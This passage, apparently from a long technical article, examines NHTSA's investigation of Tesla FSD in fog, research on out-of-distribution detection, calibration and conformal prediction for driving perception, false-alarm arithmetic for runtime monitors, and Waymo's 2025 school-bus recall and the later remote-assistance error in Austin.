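In 2024 and again in 2026, NHTSA asked for mileage in each driving mode. Those figures cover all weather, but calculating a crash rate for fog requires the miles driven in fog. To judge whether FSD is more dangerous than an unaided driver, the agency would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions. Neither a large total mileage nor a count of nine crashes would be enough to make that comparison.

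These crashes also don't show how often the degradation detection fails, because NHTSA selected only cases in which visibility was poor, FSD was engaged and a crash followed. The sample leaves out every case in which the software recognised fog and the driver took over in time. The rise from four crashes to nine doesn't show that FSD became more dangerous either, because investigators spent 17 months looking for more cases.

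NHTSA also changed its definition of a relevant crash. In 2024, it included crashes in which FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In 2026, it cut this to 15 seconds, which excludes a crash in which the driver took over in thick fog 20 seconds before impact.

### The investigation in December 2026

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). They include those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and the measures against false braking. The list of conditions that the system cannot recognise was still due in August.

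Tesla's answers do not appear to have been made public, and no recall or closure of the investigation is known. 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as open on 5 December. It also reports that FSD version 15, released in November, adjusts the car's speed control for bad weather. Slowing down early would address the problem more directly than a warning, but the only results the article mentions are a few owners' accounts of driving in fog, which are very weak evidence that the adjustment works.

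Much of the evidence may stay secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that one of Tesla's earlier answers has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla made similar requests for data on 22 incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and on eight in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). In the 2026 request, it argued that competitors could learn how its software works and how it investigates crashes. A federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions may remain confidential in a lawsuit brought by the publisher of The Washington Post, as Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Outsiders would need those details to tell whether glare contributed to a crash and whether the car had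 the update. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same difficulty about three further deaths, which nobody has publicly linked to poor visibility.

Tesla has begun to operate cars with no driver to warn. In May 2025, NHTSA asked how its planned robotaxis would handle reduced visibility, according to Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025). On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that they lack a conventional steering wheel and brake pedal. If a Cybercab's cameras lose their view, the car has to recognise this and slow down or stop by itself.

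## Can a neural network tell that it does not recognise something? The experiments

Tesla's degradation detection looks for spoiled images, but a sharp image can also mislead a network if it shows something missing from the training data. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution. Researchers have tried several methods to detect these inputs, or at least to stop networks from giving them high confidence scores. Most work well on data like that used to tune them, but much less well in new conditions, where a car needs them most.

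### Why an unfamiliar object can get a high score

Softmax shares always add up to one, so a network whose only classes are pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle has to divide all its confidence among those three, even if the camera shows a deer.

The shares depend only on the gaps between the raw numbers. For the scooter rider in the first section, raw numbers of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.7 gave the top type a share of 0.51. Multiplying all three numbers by five would raise that share to 0.88, and multiplying them by ten would raise it to 0.98. An unfamiliar object therefore gets a high score if there are large gaps between its top raw number and the others.

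*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of network is highly confident almost everywhere far from its training data. The units in these networks pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the raw numbers change at a constant rate in any given direction. If someone keeps changing a training example in the same direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the gaps between the raw numbers almost always keep growing, and the top share approaches 1.

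Every pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, which limits how much a camera image can change. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence therefore cannot become arbitrarily high for images. The proof explains why nothing in the design of such a network lowers its confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but only experiments can show how overconfident it is on real images.

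### Overconfidence on familiar data

Networks can be overconfident even on the kind of data they were trained on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

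They measured the mismatch with a figure called expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 400 have 0.70 and 0.65. The error is then

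0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 per cent.

Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the share of wrong answers on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the quality of the network's probabilities got worse. They found that overconfidence increases with network size and some modern training practices, but caution that they did not prove what causes it.

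### Rescaling, ensembles and distance

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw numbers by a constant *T* before applying softmax, choosing the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled images that the network did not train on. With *T* = 2, the scooter rider's top share falls from 0.51 to 0.43. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this cannot reduce accuracy, because the order of the types stays the same. But the same *T* applies to every object, whether it is a deer or a pedestrian. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, replace the constant with a rising step function that converts each score into the accuracy measured at that level. They have the same limitation, since two objects with the same score still get the same correction.

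An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar objects because training pushed them toward the same answers. If the training data included no deer, the networks might give a deer "pedestrian" shares of 0.97, 0.20, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.08. The average, 0.54, is much lower than the first network's 0.97, and the wide spread also warns that the object may be unfamiliar. However, five networks need about five times the computing power of one.

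Bayesian methods assume that many settings of a network's weights would fit the training data about equally well. Ideally, the software would average the predictions from all these settings, weighted by their plausibility. This is impossible for a large network, so engineers approximate it. In variational inference, they learn a simple probability distribution for each weight and draw several sets of weights from these distributions. In Monte Carlo dropout, they run one network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some of its units each time. As with an ensemble, widely differing predictions suggest that the training data were not enough to determine the answer.

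A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called features, which its last layer uses to classify the image. Distance methods use these features instead of the final scores. Engineers store the features of the training images, and the monitor measures how far a new image's features are from those of, for example, the fifth-nearest stored image. Instead of storing all the features, engineers can fit a density model that estimates how common such features were in training. A large distance or a low density means that the input is unfamiliar. Both approaches need only one pass through the main network, but they work only if its features distinguish the new thing from the old ones. If a network learned to detect pedestrians by their upright shape, it might give a statue the features of an ordinary pedestrian.

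### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. The usual version works like this:

1. Engineers choose an acceptable error rate, say 10 per cent.
2. They run the network on 99 labelled objects that it did not train on. For each one, they calculate an error score of 1 minus the share that the network gave to the correct type.
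3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. On the road, the software includes every type whose own error score is at most 0.80, which means every type with a share of at least 0.20.

The scooter rider, with shares of 0.51 for pedestrian, 0.35 for bicycle and 0.14 for unknown, would get the set {pedestrian, bicycle}. The planner would then have to allow for both walking and riding speeds.

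The guarantee comes from ranking the error scores. If the new object is just like the 99 calibration objects, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct type. This holds for any network, however bad, because a bad network produces larger sets.

But the new object and the calibration examples have to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their probabilities. This assumption fails if engineers calibrate in summer and the car drives in snow. It also fails for a deer if the calibration set contains no deer, and no set of labels can include a type that the network does not have.

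Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average, so good results by day can hide bad ones at night, as they can with calibration. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input from finite data without further assumptions. Engineers can get a guarantee for day and another for night by calibrating on each separately, but they need enough labelled examples of both.

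Conformal prediction can work on data unlike those the network was trained on, as long as the calibration data resemble the new data. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, trained a detector on one driving dataset and used it on another, called CODA. They allowed a 10 per cent error rate for each of the four edges of an object's outline, which guarantees that at least 60 per cent of whole outlines are right. About 70 per cent were right on CODA, nearly as good as on the original dataset. However, they appear to have calibrated on CODA examples before testing on others from the same dataset, which a car driving into an unexpected dust storm could not do because it would have no labelled examples of that storm.

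### Testing the methods on altered images

In the best-known early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs altered by 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy.

Every method got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on the original photographs and under weak distortion, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger distortion. Ensembles of ten networks held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters in each layer did no better than the original, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

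The researchers also tested networks trained on handwritten digits on a completely different set of images, so every possible answer was wrong. Most methods still gave high confidence. Variational inference gave the lowest confidence on these images, but it was also the least accurate on ordinary digits.

### Results on driving perception in 2026

Driving software must find and classify many objects in one scene, and methods that work on single photographs do not always work for this task. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on recordings of city driving and on versions of them with ten kinds of artificial corruption. The table gives the calibration error of their lidar detector. The recalibration in the second and third rows is isotonic regression, fitted separately for each type of object.

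| Method | Normal data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Recalibration | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Recalibration that also uses feature density | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Recalibration helped considerably, but its error nearly quadrupled on the corrupted data, and adding feature density barely helped there. Feature density helped more with a camera detector that the researchers trained and calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested in Singapore, cutting the error from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent.

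Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse than no recalibration, even on normal data. Each network in an ensemble produces its own list of objects, and software has to work out which entries refer to the same object. In crowded scenes, the software merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. The poor results therefore came at least partly from the merging, and they contradict Ovadia and colleagues' result less than they seem to.

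Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a conformal guarantee holds at night. They set a camera detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20 per cent of objects. With the same threshold at night, it missed 28 to 36 per cent. A separate threshold for night restored the 20 per cent limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for any planner to use. The detector was trained on general photographs rather than driving scenes, so a purpose-built one should do better. Separate thresholds also require the car to identify the conditions it is in, and the researchers' own camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

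They propose letting engineers decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Call that number *λ* and suppose that a detection has probability *p* of being a real object. Keeping it costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it costs *λp*. The software should therefore keep the detection if

*p* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + *λ*).

With *λ* = 10, that means keeping anything with a probability of at least 9.1 per cent. This is the best rule only if the probabilities are right. On ordinary driving images, their calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In fog, about 17 per cent of the detections near that threshold were real, so the probabilities were too low and the software would discard real objects it should have kept. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a change of conditions can make a detector underconfident as well as overconfident, and that correcting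 either is difficult without labelled data from the new conditions.

Large models trained on huge collections of images and text might seem better able to recognise unusual dangers. Marques and colleagues showed two such models front-camera images from simulated driving, with the car's planned path drawn on each, and asked whether the path was safe. They counted a path as unsafe if following it led to a collision within 2.5 seconds.

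| Monitor | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as supplied | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos, as supplied | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The calibrated versions use a form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to calibration scenes similar to the current one. The target was to flag 90 per cent of unsafe frames. Without the weighting, the monitors flagged only 77.5 and 80.5 per cent, probably because the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios, which violated the assumption behind the guarantee. The weighted method nearly reached the target, but the result is sensitive to its settings.

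About 16 per cent of the test frames were unsafe, far more than in normal driving. Even so, only about a quarter of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms were correct. In normal driving, almost all of its alarms would be false.

### 1,800 false alarms an hour

Researchers often compare monitors at a setting where each wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal inputs. For a camera that delivers 10 frames a second, that is 1,800 false alarms in 36,000 frames every hour, and a car that braked at each one would brake every two seconds on average.

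An obvious remedy is to react only when the monitor flags several frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Counting each unbroken run of flags as one alarm, the number of false alarms an hour for *k* flags in a row is

36,000 × 0.95 × 0.05^*k*.

The 0.95 is there because a run can start only after an unflagged frame.

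But consecutive frames are not independent. A frame taken a tenth of a second later shows nearly the same scene, so an oddly painted lorry that triggers one false flag will probably trigger another. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather lasts for minutes. Suppose the monitor still flags 5 per cent of normal frames, but after one false flag there is a 90 per cent chance of another in the next frame. The 1,800 flags then come in about 180 runs, averaging 10 frames each.

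| Flags needed in a row | False alarms an hour if frames are independent | False alarms an hour if flags come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 |
| 2 | 86 | 162 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 118 |

Requiring three flags in a row removes nearly all the false alarms if they occur independently from frame to frame, but fewer than one in five if they come in runs. With runs, reducing them to about one an hour would take 50 flags in a row, or five seconds, in which a car at 60 mph travels 134 metres.

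Waiting for several flags also delays genuine alarms. Even if misses are independent from frame to frame, a monitor that flags 80 per cent of unfamiliar frames takes about half a second on average to produce three flags in a row. One that flags 45 per cent takes 1.8 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels nearly 50 metres. If its misses come in runs, the car may reach the object before the monitor produces three flags in a row.

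Genuine alarms are also rare. If a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar situation once in 100 hours and has 4.3 false alarms an hour, it will have 430 false alarms for each such situation. The Patriot crews faced the same problem. Engineers therefore need a false-alarm rate much lower than 5 per cent, or a response that does little harm when the alarm is false.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

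A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can also flag inputs that the detector handles correctly and miss ones that it gets wrong. A car in carnival decorations may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the detector finds it and the planner avoids it. The detector can also miss a half-hidden pedestrian in an ordinary street.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested several monitors that rejected photographs in which a detector seemed likely to miss someone. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They set each monitor to a 5 per cent false alarm rate. If a monitor is useful, the detector should find a higher proportion of the people in the photographs that remain.

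Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs raised the figure to only 65.1–65.5 per cent, hardly better than rejecting photographs at random. The researchers also trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures. This monitor, which compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, raised the figure to 84.5 per cent.

The trained monitor had an advantage because it was the only one trained on labelled failures. It also lost much of its lead on unfamiliar images. In photographs of bad weather, it raised the proportion of people found from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, compared with 68.3 for the best standard monitor. Averaged over six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and sketches, the figures were 34.2 per cent for the trained monitor and 32.8 for the best standard one. The paper's results contradict its conclusion, which gives 85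 per cent for unfamiliar images too.

Predicting failures is therefore the better approach where engineers have examples of them. Engineers still need a check for unfamiliar inputs, because a failure predictor is itself a network and can receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. On sketches, one of the standard monitors beat the failure predictor by 34.1 to 29.5 per cent. Unfamiliar inputs also matter when the detector happens to be right, because the developers have no test results showing that it will be right again.

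Neither kind of monitor measures danger. An unidentifiable object needs a reaction if it is in the lane, but not if it is on a distant pavement. Marques and colleagues' monitor comes closer to measuring danger because it evaluates the planned path, although its false alarms show how hard that is.

### Benchmarks that choose their surprises

Testing a monitor requires choosing unfamiliar images to show it. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a standard test that uses a large collection of photographs as the normal data and takes its outliers from four fixed datasets, including one of textures and two of scenes. Researchers know these outliers in advance, so they can keep adjusting a method until it does well on them. Ovadia and colleagues note that some detection methods need a known set of outliers to work. A high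 score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would flag an unexpected object on the road, such as a mattress on a motorway.

Bad results on this test are more informative than good ones. When three simple methods based on the network's output scores accepted 95 per cent of the normal photographs, they also accepted 53 to 60 per cent of the outliers. A monitor that misses more than half of the outliers its designers could have prepared for is unlikely to do better with those they could not.

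Researchers can make the tests more realistic by holding back whole situations. Marques and colleagues put all recordings of a given scenario in either the calibration set or the test set, and the Boston and Singapore experiment did the same with cities. *OODBench* (2026) tests large vision-language models on the less typical parts of existing datasets, including two driving datasets, and reports that the models generally perform worse there. Because all these tests contain only situations that someone has recorded or simulated, they can show that a monitor fails but not that it will detect every unfamiliar situation a fleet will meet.

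### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Many of these methods aim to measure either aleatoric uncertainty (chance or noise) or epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge). Researchers often treat disagreement within an ensemble as epistemic and noise in the image as aleatoric, but the boundary depends on what engineers are willing to change. More training data will not show a camera what is behind thick fog, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If engineers add a radar, some of that uncertainty disappears, which means that part was epistemic.

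Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty matters more on the road. Ries and colleagues prefer aleatoric estimates because they reflect how hard each image is, for example when an object is distant or partly hidden, whereas epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models improve. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, consider epistemic uncertainty the main problem and argue that a single probability cannot express it. In their example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a complete pack of cards is 1 in 52. Someone who doesn't know what a pack contains might also say 1 in 52, although it could hold no aces of spades or several. They recommend that networks return a range of probabilities, which would be narrow for the complete pack and wide for the unknown one.

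In tests on small photographs, methods of this kind separated outliers better than ensembles and Bayesian networks did, and were better calibrated. These results are encouraging, but they come from a paper that argues for the approach and includes its authors' own methods, and the tests did not involve driving.

A car that cannot identify what is in its lane should slow down, whether the cause is fog or a gap in the training data. Knowing which it is is more useful to engineers afterwards, when they have to decide whether to collect more images, add a sensor or keep the car out of fog.

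### What a monitor contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that the safety case's claims hold only within the operational design domain, so the system has to detect when it has left that domain. They illustrate gaps in what a network has learned with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the data do cover, because of how engineers set up the training. A distance monitor has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign and some chance of catching the rare one, but it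 could easily treat the third sign as familiar.

The safety case therefore needs test results showing which of these gaps the monitor covers, how quickly it reacts and how often it raises false alarms. It also needs evidence that the monitor and the detector do not fail together. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90 per cent of detection failures in tests. If the monitor did as well on the road, 1 pedestrian in 100,000 would be missed by both. But if both use the same camera and features, the monitor may catch only 30 per cent of the detector's failures on the road, which would leave 7 in 100,000 missed by both.

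Records from the road can test these claims, provided that engineers do not combine them into one average, which could hide a high failure rate on rainy nights. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as windy, rainy nights, and keeping a separate estimate for each. Every estimate carries an uncertainty of

2 ÷ (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of observations in that situation. With 18 observations the uncertainty is 0.1, and with 9,998 it is 0.0002. A developer can then see where the evidence is thin, although the method still assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. If the developers did not think to include smoke as a condition, its failures will be spread among the other situations.

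### What the car should do when the alarm sounds

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance what the system does immediately after an alarm, how they will assess its effect, and how they will correct the problem. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, write that when conditions are outside the domain, the system should refuse to start driving or, if already driving, promptly begin a safe fallback such as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. They tested whether vision-language models could recognise such conditions, using 2,320 images of 232 features such as road markings and types of weather. On these images they measured only how often a model found the right feature, so the results don't show how often it would stop a car for a condition that was not there.

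Too many flags are false for the car to make a full stop at every one. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a detection network is unsure about obstacles, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. It could also slow down slightly and leave a larger gap, which does little harm if the alarm is false and gives the car more time if it is real. If the flags continue, or another sensor detects something in the lane, the car can brake harder. Zimmermann and colleagues also mention asking a human operator, which is useful only if the car is already moving slowly enough to wait for the answer.

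The fallback must not depend on the information that the alarm has flagged as doubtful. Cruise's robotaxi tried to pull over using tracking data that had put the injured woman in the wrong place. If the monitor indicates that the cameras are unreliable, changing lanes to reach the kerb may be more dangerous than slowing to a stop in the current lane. On a fast road, though, stopping in the lane may be more dangerous because of the traffic behind. Developers have to decide what the car should do on each type of road before it drives there.

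## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed school buses. In at least a dozen cases, the software had recognised the bus, and the car had stopped or begun to stop. The car then drove on while the bus was still signalling, because the software had wrongly inferred that the car was in the way. A monitor for unfamiliar objects would probably not have flagged the buses.

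Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When children get on or off an American school bus, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out on an arm. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped while these signals are on. The rule protects children who cross in front of the bus, where a passing driver may see them too late.

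### A correct detection and a wrong inference

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had long included features to keep the car from impeding "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car yielding to a school bus might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way.

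This makes sense for a city bus. If a robotaxi is blocking one that is trying to pull out on a narrow street, the robotaxi should move. But a school bus with its stop arm extended is not trying to pull out. The software acted on its prediction even though the arm and the lights were strong evidence against it.

A better classifier would not have helped, because a score for an object's type doesn't indicate what the object will do next. The software could have correctly labelled the bus "school bus" with a score of 0.99 and still been wrong about what the bus was about to do.

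Waymo's remedy was to give staying stopped for a signalling school bus priority over clearing the way for other vehicles. The recall report does not mention any correction to the predictions. The priority rule is more robust than a better prediction because it holds even when the prediction is wrong, but it still depends on perception, since it applies only if the software recognises that the signals are on.

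Waymo also argued that its sensors remained fully able to detect people while a car passed a bus, and reported no collisions. Detecting people reduces the danger but does not remove it, because sensors cannot see a child hidden by the bus. A car passing at 15 mph that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 6.6 metres to stop, so it would hit a child who stepped out five metres ahead. In one Austin incident, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a letter from the school district's lawyer quoted in Claims Journal (2025).

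### From the August release to the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the changed predictions |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
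| 20 November | Austin's school district writes to Waymo about 19 violations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo changed the software's predictions in August, and older features that relied on them then sent the cars past the buses. Those features had caused no known problem of this kind before the change. Engineers who tested the new predictions only by their average error could have seen an improvement, since school buses are a tiny share of what a car encounters. To catch the defect, they would have had to run the whole system on scenes with stopped school buses and check that the car stayed stopped until the stop arm retracted. Waymo has not published what it tested. Any road tests in the weeks before the release would have fallen largely in the school holidays, when few school buses run.

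A gradual release helps less when a failure is rare. Suppose the software fails once in 1,000 encounters and each car meets one stopped bus per school day. A trial fleet of 50 cars would produce one failure every 20 school days, while 3,000 cars would produce three a day. The first known event came about a week after the broad deployment.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the news, because its standing order covers only crashes and these cars had not hit anyone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the event in Atlanta that prompted the investigation. A robotaxi came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. This happened on 22 September, the same date as the first event Waymo lists, but it is unclear from either document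 whether they are the same event. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been other such events.

### What Waymo's monitoring caught and what the bus cameras caught

Waymo's monitoring found the 22 September event, which led to no citation. In October, its engineers investigated an increase in how often the cars passed buses with their stop arms out, and traced it to the August release. An increase implies that the cars had sometimes done this before. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

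Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, as Ekbatani reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between the first week of school and the letter of 20 November. The difference between 19 and 12 may be partly due to dates, since the school year began before most cars had the new software.

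Some of the 19 violations also appear to involve a different failure. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes videos of cars that did not stop for the bus at all. The recall report covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then went on. It mentions that the update included other improvements around school buses but does not describe them. Fully fixing the recalled defect could therefore still leave violations with another cause.

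The cameras on the buses provided a check that did not depend on Waymo's perception. If a company searches its records for cases in which its software detected a bus's stop arm and the car passed anyway, it will miss every case in which the software failed to detect the arm. A camera on the bus records those cases too, but not all buses have one. Education Week (2026) reported that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations, but that is weak evidence of good behaviour unless someone was recording.

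### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars passed another stopped school bus in Austin, apparently for a different reason. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary.

Just before 8 am, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a human elsewhere advises a driverless car without steering it. Another vehicle passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered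 "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The new rule could not prevent this, because it takes effect only once the system determines that the bus is signalling. The system left that decision to a person, who got it wrong. NHTSA had already asked about this arrangement in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. The first request was for the role of remote assistance and the criteria that the car or the worker uses to decide that the car may proceed past a stopped school bus.

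### What a human answer adds

How much a "No" should change the estimated chance that the signals are on depends on how likely they were to be on beforehand and how often the worker is wrong. The table uses invented figures to show the chance that the signals are on after a "No", assuming the worker misreads them equally often whether they are on or off.

| Chance before asking | Worker wrong 5% of the time | Worker wrong 20% of the time |
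|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% |

A fairly reliable worker's answer removes most of the doubt when the software has no evidence either way about the signals. But if the software already has good evidence that they are on, there is still a large chance that children are boarding after a single "No" from the worker. The NTSB has not published the probability that the car's software assigned to the signals, so outsiders cannot tell which row applied in Austin.

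The table is also based on the assumption that the worker's errors are independent of the software's. A remote worker presumably sees the bus through the car's own cameras, so if glare washes out the red lights, the worker may miss them for the same reason the software did. The traffic may also have misled the worker. Four vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the answer came, which could have made the bus look merely parked. This is a guess, as the NTSB has not explained the "No" or described what the worker could see.

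The question also combines two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" does not show which one the worker doubted. An unsure worker needs a third answer, "can't tell", that keeps the car where it is. Without that option, the worker's uncertainty goes unrecorded, just as a classifier's uncertainty is lost when the software passes on only the top label.

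Waiting for the bus to leave would have delayed the empty car by perhaps a minute. Because the delay is so short, Waymo could require confirmation beyond one remote worker's "No" before a car passes a stopped school bus, such as a second worker's agreement or a clear view of the stop arm folded against the bus. Remote advice is more useful when the car has stopped for something it cannot interpret and waiting would not help, such as a fallen tree with a gap beside it. Cruise's remote staff had no chance to advise the car because it had already moved, whereas the car in Austin waited for advice and would have been safer without it. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote operators.

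### Are human drivers any better?

One of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January was Waymo's. By the time the cameras had caught 19 Waymo violations, the district had sent out more than 6,700 citations since August, so Waymo accounted for about 1 in 350.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports Waymo's claim that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopped school buses. Waymo published no figures for the comparison, and the Austin numbers are not enough to check it because the result depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. If that share was 1 in 100, Waymo's cars broke the law less often than the average driver, but if it was 1 in 1,000, they broke it almost three times as often. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the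 number needed for the comparison, but the answer is not public.

The district complained that the violations kept recurring. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of its police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo knew about the violations, because it paid every ticket on time. The comparison is a little unfair, because a human's ticket concerns one driver and Waymo's tickets went to a whole fleet. But the cars all run the same software, so a fine changes nothing on the road until engineers change that software, and then every car should change at once. There is therefore reason to expect more of a fleet after a software fix than of thousands of drivers who have each been fined.

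### Did the fix work?

The district wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo told it on 5 November that the updates were in place. These five are poor evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November and some of the cars involved may have had the old software. Later violations are harder to explain that way. The district counted 24 violations by the middle of January and had issued 25 tickets by early March. If each violation led to one ticket, the rates were roughly as follows.

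| Period | School weeks | Violations | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to 20 November | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 21 November to mid-January | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Mid-January to early March | 7 | 1 | 0.1 |

At the autumn rate, the second period would have had about seven violations. Five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four, so these figures do not show that the November update helped in Austin. The third period would have had about ten violations at that rate, and the chance of one or none is below 1 in 1,000, so something changed early in 2026. It could have been further software changes, new instructions to remote staff or fewer cars near the buses.

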